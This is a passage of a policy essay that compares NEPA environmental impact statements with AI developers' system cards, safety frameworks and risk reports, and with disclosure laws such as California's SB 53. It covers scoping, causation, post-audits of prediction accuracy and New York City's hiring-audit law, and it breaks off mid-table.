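# Lessons from Impact Statements for AI Developers' Disclosures of Societal Risk

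## Impact statements, AI safety documents and what makes a disclosure informative

An impact statement predicts the harmful and beneficial effects of a decision before anyone makes it. In 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) began requiring US federal agencies to write these statements, describing how a dam, motorway or timber sale would affect its surroundings. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now publish documents with a similar purpose. These companies warn of lost jobs, cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that escape control, but they seldom say how large the harm would be, whom it would affect, when it would happen or how likely it is. The environmental record is relevant to this gap because, over more than fifty years, agencies, courts and scientists have learned which rules lead to useful predictions and which lead to long, noncommittal documents.

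OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the report on tests and risks that the company released with the model in March 2023, contains a typical AI warning about employment: "GPT-4 or subsequent models may lead to the automation of certain jobs." No employment figure, at any date, could contradict this warning. It would hold whether, ten years later, employers had replaced nobody with AI or half of all office workers had lost their jobs, because "may" allows for nothing happening, "subsequent models" sets no end date and "certain jobs" could be any number of jobs. The warning had some use in 2023 as a pointer for policymakers who had not yet considered the subject, but it did not help readers judge whether to expect ten thousand lost jobs or ten million.

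### How an environmental impact statement comes about

NEPA covers "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment", including private projects that need federal money or a federal permit. The agency in charge first screens the proposal. If the project belongs to a class that the agency has already found harmless, such as routine maintenance, a categorical exclusion lets it go ahead with little paperwork. If the agency does not know how serious the effects will be, it writes a shorter environmental assessment, which ends in either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to prepare a full environmental impact statement (EIS). In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported an estimate that full statements made up less than 1 per cent of NEPA reviews and exclusions about 95 per cent.

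For the few projects that remain, the agency announces that it will write a statement and starts scoping, in which it decides which effects, alternatives and affected people to cover and asks other agencies and the public what it has missed. It then publishes a draft that compares the proposal with other ways of meeting the same need and with doing nothing. The 1978 regulations of the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, gave the public at least 45 days to comment. The agency had to answer those comments in the final statement, then wait at least 30 more days before signing a record of decision that set out its choice and its reasons. NEPA requires the agency to examine and publish the consequences before it decides, but not to choose the least harmful option.

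This sequence has since loosened. In 2023 Congress limited most statements to 150 pages and two years of preparation. In 2025 the Council withdrew its regulations and left each agency to follow its own procedures. Some agencies, including the Department of the Interior, stopped requiring public comment on the draft. Other countries copied the older, fuller sequence.

Agencies often do not write their own impact statements. Consultants do much of the work, frequently paid by the company that wants the permit, and since 2023 the law has let that company prepare the statement itself under the agency's supervision. Whoever writes the statement may therefore have a stake in its conclusions. To address this, NEPA requires the agency to evaluate the text independently and take responsibility for it.

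The model spread quickly. California passed its own version in 1970, the European Community adopted a directive in 1985, and the World Bank began to require assessments in 1989. Richard Morgan, a geographer, found in a 2012 review that 191 of the 193 members of the United Nations either had national legislation on environmental impact assessment or had signed an international instrument that refers to it. Impact assessment has become a profession, with branches for social and health effects. Bond and Dusík (2025) report in *Artificial intelligence in impact assessment* that 1,043 delegates from 83 countries attended the profession's international association conference that year.

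### What AI developers publish

System cards grew out of "model cards", short standard descriptions of a machine-learning model that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in 2019. Developers usually publish a system card on the day they release a model. It describes what the model can do, how staff and outsiders tested it for dangerous abilities, what the tests found and which safeguards are in place. Much of this is concrete. For example, another laboratory can try to reproduce a score on a named test. The language tends to be vaguer where the developer discusses the model's effects on society.

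A safety framework is a developer's standing policy for successive models. It names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and sets out the safeguards the developer will have in place once a model has them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) was an early example. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

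Risk reports are a newer kind of document, in which a developer periodically makes a case for how large the risks from its models are, given its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic published one on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people gave it. Two weeks later, the company rewrote its framework and committed to regular Risk Reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of Anthropic's board, has had the power to request outside review of these reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers. Of the documents developers publish, risk reports are the closest in purpose to impact statements because they are about the size of the harm.

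Unlike an impact statement under NEPA, a system card is published without a draft first. The public sees it after the developer has decided to release the model, and no government agency takes responsibility for the text.

### What the disclosure laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, was the template for the laws in New York and Illinois. All three place their main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million and a model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk (which the laws limit to mass casualties or very large property damage), the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card with this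 content meets the requirement, according to the statute's text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, relies less on publication. Its signatories send their framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, and they publish summaries only where necessary to reduce risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

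Some of these requirements are not yet in force. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as scheduled when it passed (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's act on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin only in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In Europe, the obligations underlying the Code have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Tech Policy Press reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft,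 Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta has not.

California may soon go further than SB 53. According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, compulsory third-party oversight and an emergency power to shut systems down on 18 November 2026. These proposals have not changed SB 53.

Supporters of starting with disclosure argue that legislators do not yet know enough to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to produce the missing evidence. Under this approach, companies design their own precautions and disclose what supports them, and public bodies check the claims. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, also calls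 mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

Whether a disclosure provides evidence depends on its contents, and the laws leave much of that open. SB 53 requires summaries of assessments and their results, but not a probability, a date or a number of people affected. A developer could comply by reporting that it had assessed a risk and found it acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail required in a framework as one of the questions still unsettled in California.

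The European Code comes closer to requiring forecasts. Signatories must estimate the likelihood and severity of each serious risk, although they may do so in words. They must also project when their models will pass the highest risk tier reached so far, and give the assumptions and forecasting methods behind the date. Later events could prove that projection wrong, but it is part of the framework that signatories send to the AI Office, so the public may never see it. In California, large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and AGORA's text of the act exempts those summaries from the public records law.

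### Informative and ritual disclosure

A statement is informative if it rules out some outcomes, if it would change a reasonable reader's probabilities, and if someone outside the company can check it. Some statements meet only part of this test. "The model will not end civilisation before 2100" rules something out, but nobody can check it in time to act on the answer. "Some users will ask the model for medical advice" is easy to check, but readers already believe it.

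Bayes' rule makes the condition about probabilities exact:

new odds of harm = old odds × P(statement, if the harm is coming) / P(statement, if it is not)

The fraction is the probability that the developer publishes the statement if harm follows, divided by the probability that it does so if no harm follows. A developer would print the GPT-4 caveat about jobs in either case, so the fraction is close to 1 and the reader's odds barely change. The same applies to any warning that every developer attaches to every model, even if it is true. Suppose instead that a company issues a specific warning in 80 per cent of the cases where harm follows and in 20 per cent of those where it does not. The fraction is then 4. A reader who had put the chance of harm at 5 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 19, should move to 4 to 19, or about 17 per cent.

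OpenAI could have written in 2023 that it saw a 20 per cent chance that the number of US customer-service representatives, as counted by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, would fall by at least a tenth by May 2025. A call-centre operator or a labour ministry could have used that forecast to plan, and anyone could now look up the result. One result would not prove the company right or wrong, because a 20 per cent forecast is compatible with both outcomes. But if a forecaster puts many events at 20 per cent, about one in five should happen, and a very different rate would count against the forecaster.

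Precise statements expose developers to criticism when they fall short. In its original framework, Anthropic promised to test its models every three months. In October 2024 it reviewed its own record and reported that the latest round had been three days late. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months because rushed tests are worse tests. That reason is fair, but Anthropic could be late only because it had named a number. If it had promised to test "regularly", it would have had nothing to admit. Every developer that drafts a disclosure has the same incentive to be vague.

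Exact wording is also not enough if a threshold is hard to measure. Early in 2026, Anthropic set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is met when AI compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers pointed out that this could refer to progress in AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities. How to measure that progress remained unresolved. Weeks before setting the threshold, Anthropic had written that concluding its latest model had not reached an earlier one required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

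A ritual disclosure satisfies a requirement but gives readers nothing they could use or check. The term comes from Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics and author of *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Power studied the spread of auditing from company accounts to hospitals, universities and public services. He argued that auditors increasingly examined an organisation's internal controls, because the quality of its work was too hard to judge directly. Organisations responded by making themselves easy to audit. The public was reassured but often learned little about whether patients or students were better off. This can happen without bad faith, since everyone involved may be doing the job as the rules define it.

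The audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows how the problem could arise with AI. In the version of the bill on the legislature's website, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. An auditor could truthfully approve a developer whose risk estimates were wrong by a factor of a hundred, provided the developer had followed its procedures, so the accuracy of the estimates needs a separate check. The audit still has value because the auditor sees unredacted documents and can discover that a company skipped a test it claims to have run.

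### Where the comparison comes from and where it fails

Legal scholars applied impact statements to computing before the current AI companies had much to disclose. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, argued in 2015 that mass surveillance resembles pollution and that those who plan it should first publish a statement of its effects on privacy. In 2017 Andrew Selbst proposed "algorithmic impact statements," explicitly modeled on NEPA, for police departments that want to buy predictive software. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, extended the idea in 2018 to automated decisions across public agencies. All three proposals addressed particular systems in particular settings, such as cameras in a city or software in a police force. A general-purpose model that hundreds of millions of people use for unrelated purposes is less like the projects that environmental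 impact statements were designed for.

AI models and the rules around them change far faster than dams do. A dam stays in place much as its engineers designed it, so biologists can count the fish before construction and again ten years later. Anthropic, by contrast, put four successive versions of its framework into effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026, while NEPA allows two years for a single statement. A forecast that took two years might describe a product no longer on sale. Environmental practice partly addresses this problem by requiring agencies to supplement a statement when significant new information appears. SB 53 likewise calls for a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model, but the developer defines "substantially" in its own framework.

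A dam also has one builder, so if the river below it runs dry, there is little doubt about the cause. But if a publisher dismisses its translators after its staff have tried AI models from four companies, no record can show how many of the lost jobs each company caused. NEPA's regulations addressed a similar problem by requiring agencies to assess cumulative effects, which meant adding the effects of their own project to those of other projects nearby, whoever was responsible for them. An AI developer could likewise forecast the total effect of the whole industry, though it could then blame its rivals for a bad result. It could not blame them for events that its own records capture, such as how many of its users show signs of a mental-health crisis in a given month.

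## Choosing which harms are assessed

A developer can publish an exact, checkable forecast about one harm and leave out a larger one. Under NEPA, agencies choose which harms to assess in a step called scoping, which the 1978 regulations required them to carry out publicly. After publishing a notice in the Federal Register, an agency had to invite other federal agencies, state and local governments, affected Native American tribes, the project's sponsor and any other interested people, including likely opponents, to take part. Many agencies also held public meetings. The agency then picked the significant issues for detailed study and dropped the others, briefly explaining why each would not have a significant effect or which earlier document had covered it.

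For a new port, an agency would have to decide whether to cover the access road in the same impact statement, whether to examine a smaller port or another site, and how far along the coast to assess the effects of extra shipping. Local people can improve these decisions because they often know things the agency's engineers do not, such as where a village fishes in winter. Their knowledge is most useful before the analysis begins, when adding a topic is easy. SB 53 has no comparable step, so a developer can decide what its risk assessments cover without asking anyone outside the company.

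### How a scope fails

In the early 1980s, the US Forest Service planned a logging road in Idaho's Nez Perce National Forest. It assessed the road by itself, found no significant impact, and postponed assessing the timber sales that the road would serve. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had to consider the road and the sales together, because the timber was the reason for building the road and could not be removed without it. Splitting a project is tempting because each piece may fall below the threshold for a full statement even if the whole is well above it.

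The same arithmetic applies to separate projects. Suppose ten unrelated timber sales each remove 3 per cent of a woodpecker's original habitat. Each sale's assessment could accurately describe the loss as minor, although the bird would lose 30 per cent of its habitat in total. The duty to assess cumulative effects was meant to prevent this. AI developers face a similar problem if they compare each new model only with the one before it. Each release might give a would-be poisoner slightly more help than the last, without any single increase looking significant.

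An agency can also fail by covering too much. Opponents can sue over an omitted topic, so it is safer to write a few paragraphs about everything. The 1978 regulations called for statements that were "analytic rather than encyclopedic" and that discussed effects in proportion to their significance, but statements grew long anyway. The one for an 88-mile Utah railway, the subject of the Supreme Court's *Seven County* decision in 2025, ran to 3,600 pages, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a group that favours narrower reviews. Few readers could find the most important effects in a document of that size, even if the analysis was thorough.

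### How close the cause must be

Almost any decision has endless consequences, so agencies need a rule for how far to trace them. Two unanimous Supreme Court rulings shaped the rule under NEPA.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983) arose from the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The accident seriously damaged one of the station's two reactors while the other was shut down for refuelling. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered letting the undamaged reactor restart, a residents' association argued that this would cause severe psychological distress and weaken the surrounding communities, since doctors and businesses would avoid the area. The Commission declined to take evidence on these claims. A lower court ordered it to consider them, but the Supreme Court reversed that order.

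All sides agreed that NEPA could cover effects on health, including psychological health. The Court objected to the chain of causes, because it read the statute as requiring a "reasonably close causal relationship" between the harm and a change in the physical environment. In this case, restarting the reactor would create a risk of an accident, residents would perceive the risk, and the perception would make them ill. The justices reasoned that a risk is "by definition, unrealized in the physical world", so it could not count as an environmental change. They distinguished illness caused by perceiving a risk from the harm an actual accident would do, which the Commission had already considered.

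The severity of the harm made no difference. The justices imagined federal rules so strict that they forced good hospitals to close. Patients might die as a result, but NEPA would not require a statement about those deaths because they would not follow from a change in the physical environment. The Court also reasoned that agencies would need psychiatric expertise unrelated to their main work and would struggle to separate distress about a danger from distress about losing a political argument. Dougherty (1983) accepted the result but argued that NEPA's legislative history gives health the highest priority and that the opinion left questions unresolved.

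The U.S. Supreme Court case *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004) concerned exhaust fumes from Mexican lorries. The president had decided to end a long ban on Mexican haulage companies operating throughout the United States, but Congress barred the government from processing their applications until a federal safety agency issued new rules. When the agency assessed the environmental effects of its rules, it left out the fumes from the lorries that would then enter the country.

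The lorries could not have come without the rules, so the rules were a cause of the pollution in the ordinary sense. The Court held that this was not enough, because the law required the agency to register any haulier that met the safety and financial requirements and gave it no power to refuse lorries over their emissions. A forecast of those emissions could not have changed its decision. Sachs (2004) argued in *The Supreme Court Decision To Let Mexican Trucks Roll* that the ruling weakened both NEPA and the Clean Air Act. The ruling did leave a gap, since the president could have kept the lorries out but NEPA does not apply to presidents.

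### Harm done by a model's users

Neither ruling binds AI developers, but together they suggest how to decide which user actions belong in an assessment. Suppose a fraudster uses a model to write convincing emails from a bank. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can refuse the request, look for suspicious patterns and close the account, so it cannot claim, as the safety agency did, that it had no power to prevent the harm. A developer that lets people download a model gives up most of this control at release, but it has full control when it decides whether to release the model, so an assessment written before that decision should count the harm.

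A harm can belong in an assessment even when someone other than the developer makes the final choice. Highway agencies, for example, have long forecast the exhaust that motorists will produce on a new motorway. Job losses are a harder case, because an employer who cannot buy one company's model may buy a rival's and dismiss the same staff. One developer may therefore have little power to prevent those losses, even if the industry as a whole causes them.

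The reasoning in *Metropolitan Edison* would exclude some harms that people attribute to AI. For example, a student might give up a translation degree because she expects machines to take the work. Her loss is real, but it comes from her perception of a risk, like the distress of the residents near Three Mile Island. By contrast, when a user becomes dependent on a chatbot after months of conversation, the harm comes from the product itself, not from fear of a future event. The Court also required a change in the physical environment, but that condition comes from NEPA's wording, and AI legislators have no reason to copy it.

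They do have to choose how strong the link must be. SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, so a human user can be part of the causal chain. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The difference is large for rare disasters. A 1 in 1,000 chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic could be foreseeable and material, but the epidemic would not be probable.

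### The harms that AI rules name

SB 53 sets two conditions for a catastrophic risk, according to AGORA's copy of the act. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
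- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude most gradual harm, however large. If a chatbot contributed to 500 suicides over a year, one at a time, the act would not treat them as a catastrophe. Nor would it count a million lost jobs, because a job does not count as life or property. It also leaves out dependence on chatbots, discrimination, a slow decline in public debate and pollution from data centres. Some sudden disasters may not qualify either. A cyberattack that cost $2 billion would not meet the condition about human oversight if a criminal gang closely supervised the model throughout.

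From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year to the act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department can therefore propose that more companies assess catastrophic risk, but the act does not require it to propose more kinds of harm for this list.

The EU's Code of Practice has a broader scope. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. An appendix lists possible ones, including risks to public mental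 health, economic security and democratic processes.

This search for other risks resembles scoping. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories identify a model's risks, analyse each one, decide whether it is acceptable and add safeguards if it is not, all before putting the model on the European market. Under the recitals, they should also consider how fast people are adopting AI when they look for risks, which could bring in harms that are small today but grow with the number of users.

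The four compulsory risks do not include job loss, emotional dependence, discrimination or environmental damage. A signatory may consider these harms and conclude that they are not systemic. It could cite the EU's AI Act, which says a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. People can become attached to a much weaker chatbot, and a cheap model may be enough to replace a call-centre worker. A harm could therefore affect millions of people and still not count as systemic because less capable models also cause it.

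### What developers evaluate and what they leave out

The largest survey of what developers choose to cover, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), looks at effects on particular groups, workers and the environment. It examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outside researchers. The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven topics: 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result without much explanation, and 3 for an evaluation with enough detail for readers to understand it properly. Two people scored 390 of the items independently and gave the same score 85 per cent of the time.

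On every topic, at least half of the release reports had no evaluation.

| Topic | What a report could measure | Release reports with no evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Data and moderation labour | Pay and conditions of people who label data or screen content | 92% |
| Privacy | Leaks of personal data | 83% |
| Bias and stereotypes | Harmful associations with particular groups | 67% |
| Unequal performance | Worse results for some groups or languages | 65% |
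| Environmental costs | Energy use and carbon emissions | 59% |
| Financial costs | Cost of computing and infrastructure | 54% |
| Sensitive content | Hate speech and violent material | 50% |

The reports that did cover a topic often gave little detail. First-party reporting averaged 0.77 out of 3, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. This comparison favours outside evaluations, because the researchers found many of them by searching for these topics, but scored release reports on all seven topics whether or not the developer had tried to address them. None of the outside evaluations in the dataset covered data and moderation labour, which is hard to evaluate if the developer does not disclose whom it employs and on what terms.

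Coverage has declined over time, though not steadily. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 among the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 among the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. New companies that never reported much could account for part of this fall, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta evaluated bias in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned it only vaguely for the latest one in the sample. The average across all seven topics fell to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 and rose to 0.66 in the third, but one quarter with eleven models is too little evidence of a recovery.

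To learn why, the researchers interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit developers in September 2025. Several described commercial motives. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Sensitive content gets attention because an offensive answer can embarrass a company and its business customers. One interviewee said that bias had become something to "downplay" in the current political climate, and another said that companies stay silent about the environment to avoid looking bad. Interviewees also gave less self-serving reasons: good tests do not exist for some topics, and small organisations lack the staff to design them.

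Ten interviews are too few to show how common each motive is. The drop in environmental reporting is stronger evidence that developers sometimes choose not to disclose, because they had already shown that they could report these effects. The scores also cover only part of a developer's safety work. The study left out tests for dangers such as biological weapons, so a company could do excellent work on those and still score 0. It also left out effects on employment, inequality and public trust, which depend on how people use a model after release. Its labour category covers the people who help build AI systems, not those whom AI might replace.

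### When a company decides whether the law applies

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers have to decide whether a disclosure duty applies to them. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain automated tools to select staff to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish the results and notify applicants. The city's rules limit this duty to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which means that the tool's score is the only factor, carries more weight than any other factor or overrules human judgement. Two employers could use the same software, and the law might apply only to the one whose managers rely more heavily on the score, but outsiders cannot see how much weight managers give it.

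For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required documents in the autumn of 2023, as a job applicant might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

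These figures do not show that 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have used them in ways the rules did not cover. Some could have sent notices privately to applicants, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply. A missing report may mean that an employer broke the law or that it had no duty to report, and the public cannot tell which. The study's title refers to this uncertainty. Nobody can calculate the rate of compliance without knowing how many employers the law covers.

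The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. They contain 386 impact ratios, which compare one group's rate of selection, or of high scores, with that of the most successful group. Only nine were below 0.8, the level below which US officials traditionally suspect discrimination. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market score below 0.8. Some of the auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Employers may reasonably fear that publishing a bad result will help someone sue them.

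More audits had appeared by early November 2024, and Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 116 in 44 reports. But enforcement remained weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective", citing faulty complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The city's enforcement department had particular trouble detecting violations by employers that disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

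SB 53 leaves less room for this problem because revenue and computing power determine which developers have the main duties. The legislature also told the Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify any new definition. But a developer still judges which risks are foreseeable and material. If its transparency report omits autonomous extortion, for example, readers cannot tell whether the company tested for it and found little danger or never considered it. NEPA's 1978 regulations required an agency to explain briefly why it had dropped an issue.

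### How broad the scope should be

One argument for a narrow scope is that developers have limited time and expertise. A serious test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons needs biologists, secure facilities and careful comparison with what people can do without the model. A company that had to assess thirty other harms before each release might do all of them badly. The Supreme Court made much the same argument about agencies in 1983. Reuel and colleagues also warn that drawing attention to gaps in reporting could produce superficial compliance. Many developers already cover familiar topics such as bias in one vague sentence, and a longer compulsory list could lead them to write more such sentences.

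Supporters of a broad scope can reply that a short list draws attention away from everything else. If companies do the evaluations that the law or their customers require, as the interviewees suggest, SB 53 gives them a reason to study weapons but not dependence on chatbots. A fixed list also reflects what legislators feared when they wrote it. New harms may first show up in complaints, medical records or private conversations with a model, and no one will compile figures on them unless a law requires it or a company assigns someone to do it.

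NEPA's approach was to search widely for possible harms and then analyse only some of them. This suits AI better than either a short fixed list or a full study of every harm. A developer could name thirty possible harms in a few pages, explain why it had set most of them aside, and analyse five in detail. The explanations would take little work and would give critics something specific to dispute. The EU Code already separates identifying risks from analysing them, though most of the resulting documents go to the AI Office, not the public.

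The choice should also depend on who can observe a harm. University researchers can test a public model for stereotypes without the company's help, and the survey found hundreds of such evaluations. But researchers cannot count how many users talk to a chatbot for six hours a day, or measure the electricity that a private data centre uses to train a model. A developer can provide useful evidence on such harms by publishing the basic figures, even if it leaves the forecast to someone else.

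## How accurate environmental impact predictions have been

Nobody can tell how accurate an agency's predictions were until the project has been running for several years. Researchers have rarely done post-audits, which compare the predictions in an old impact statement with what happened. US agencies wrote 10,475 impact statements in NEPA's first decade, but most studies of how well the process works rely on experts' opinions or examine at most a dozen or two statements, as Emerson, Baldwin and colleagues found in *Toward NEPA performance* (2022). Dipper (1998), in *Monitoring and Post-auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment*, reviewed the literature and concluded that post-audits were not widespread.

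The best-known audits come from the United States, Australia and Britain. The auditors tested different predictions and used different standards of accuracy, which explains much of why one audit seems to show that most predictions came true and another that fewer than half did.

### How a post-audit works

The auditor lists every prediction in the statement, then discards those that can't be tested. For the rest, the auditor looks for measurements, usually in the developer's or the agency's files, because new monitoring is expensive and cannot show what a river was like before it was dammed. Finally, the auditor compares each prediction with the outcome.

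That comparison requires judgement. Paul Culhane, a political scientist who led the main American audit, gives an example in the conference proceedings *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (Environment Canada, 1987). In 1974 the US Army Corps of Engineers planned to blast rock out of a shipping channel near Boston. Petroleum tanks stood close to the shore, so the Corps promised that vibration at the nearest building would not exceed 0.5 inches per second. A contractor took readings on 36 days of blasting. Only three readings were above 0.23, but one of them was 0.53. Culhane's team rounded it down to 0.5 and rated the forecast as accurate. A stricter auditor would have recorded a breach, though a minor one, since the contractor also measured 0.52 when a small child jumped on a carpeted floor.

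An audit can check whether a developer met the conditions that regulators set or whether the forecasts were right, and a developer can pass one check and fail the other. *Environmental auditing* (1992), which covers artificial waterways in Western Australia, calls the first a compliance audit and the second a prediction audit, and treats them separately.

### The American audit

Culhane and his colleagues Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher drew 150 impact statements at random from those filed between 1974 and 1978. From these they chose 29 whose projects had gone ahead, including dams, harbours, highways, housing, national parks and nuclear plants. The final sample was not random, because they preferred projects that agencies had carried out before 1979, so that about five years of data would exist, and grouped the sites in ten parts of the country to save on travel.

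The 29 statements contained 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter included a number, and only one gave a numerical probability. Another 11 per cent predicted no impact, and 65 per cent were purely verbal.

The team then looked for evidence on a selection of forecasts from each statement. It had planned to compare trends before and after each project statistically, but the forecasts and data were too uneven, so it rated 239 impacts individually. Some ratings drew on years of measurements, and others on documents or the team's 120 interviews with people who knew the projects.

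The most common rating was "close", given to 65 impacts. Another 64 matched forecasts so vague that almost any result would have done so. In St Paul, Minnesota, for example, the Department of Housing and Urban Development wrote in 1977 that local schools had "sufficient capacity to handle additional students" from a planned group of apartment blocks. Enrolment at the nearest school had fallen from almost 600 to about 300 in seven years, so the forecast would have been correct whether enrolment kept falling or doubled.

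The team found only 15 impacts that were clearly inconsistent with the forecast. One involved new houses in Virginia, just north of a firing range used by the police. The housing department had made a testable prediction that there was "no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983, a group of military police shot so badly that a few dozen bullets hit several houses and gardens.

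Agencies rarely overlooked an impact altogether. The interviews turned up three that nobody had anticipated, two of them minor benefits. Agencies had mentioned five more impacts but understated them so badly that the team did not consider them properly anticipated. This is the most reassuring result of the audit, but it depends on what local informants had noticed, and they might have missed something like a slow decline in an insect population.

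### The British audit

Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) tried to test every prediction they could find for 28 British projects that had received planning permission. In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, they report following up 865 predictions through site visits, interviews and document searches. They could audit 488 of these (56 per cent), and judged 383 accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate. They found only six impacts that nobody had predicted.

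The researchers could test 488 of the 865 predictions in the documents, and 383 of those held up. That is nearly 79 per cent of the testable predictions and 44 per cent of the total. About 12 per cent of all predictions proved inaccurate, and the researchers could not test the remaining 44 per cent. The success rate for the whole set could therefore be anywhere from 44 per cent, if none of the untested predictions came true, to 88 per cent, if all of them did.

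There is no strong reason to assume that the untested predictions were as accurate as the tested ones, so the true figure may not be close to 79 per cent. Developers who keep careful records may also predict more carefully, which would make the tested predictions more accurate than the rest. But regulators may demand monitoring mainly where they expect problems, and that would have the opposite effect.

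An earlier British audit had far fewer testable predictions. In 1984 Ronald Bisset, of the University of Aberdeen, reported on 791 predictions from four assessments. His group could audit only 77 and found 57 of them probably accurate. That is 74 per cent of those audited, similar to the later result, but only 7 per cent of all 791.

### What Buckley's 44 per cent measures

Ralf Buckley, an Australian ecologist, reported in 1991 that impact predictions in his country had an average accuracy of 44 per cent, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. By coincidence, 44 per cent is also the share of predictions confirmed in Britain. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments* reports that Buckley found predictions less than 50 per cent accurate, which readers could mistakenly take to mean that more than half of them were wrong.

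Buckley measured the accuracy of each prediction by comparing the predicted and actual size of the impact and expressing the smaller as a percentage of the larger. If a company predicted that its mine would produce 100 tonnes of dust a year, the prediction would score 50 per cent whether the mine produced 200 tonnes or 50. An average of 44 per cent therefore corresponds to a typical error of a little more than a factor of two, although an average can hide a wide spread. If half the predictions were perfect and the other half were wrong by a factor of ten, the average would still be 55 per cent.

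The British researchers sorted predictions into accurate, nearly accurate and inaccurate, so their result is a share of predictions. The two measures can give different results for the same forecasts. If every impact turned out to be 25 per cent larger than predicted, each forecast would score 80 per cent on Buckley's scale. An auditor with a generous definition of "nearly accurate" would report a success rate of 100 per cent, and one who allowed a margin of only 10 per cent would report zero.

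### Why readers of the audits disagree

Michael Gerrard, an environmental law professor at Columbia University, thinks the evidence shows that predictions were mostly fairly accurate, while Buckley's result suggests that they were often far off. Much of this disagreement could come from definitions, because Culhane's 239 ratings can produce very different success rates depending on what counts as a success.

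| Definition of an accurate forecast | Impacts that qualify | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome was close to the forecast, or arguably so | 69 of 239 | 29% |
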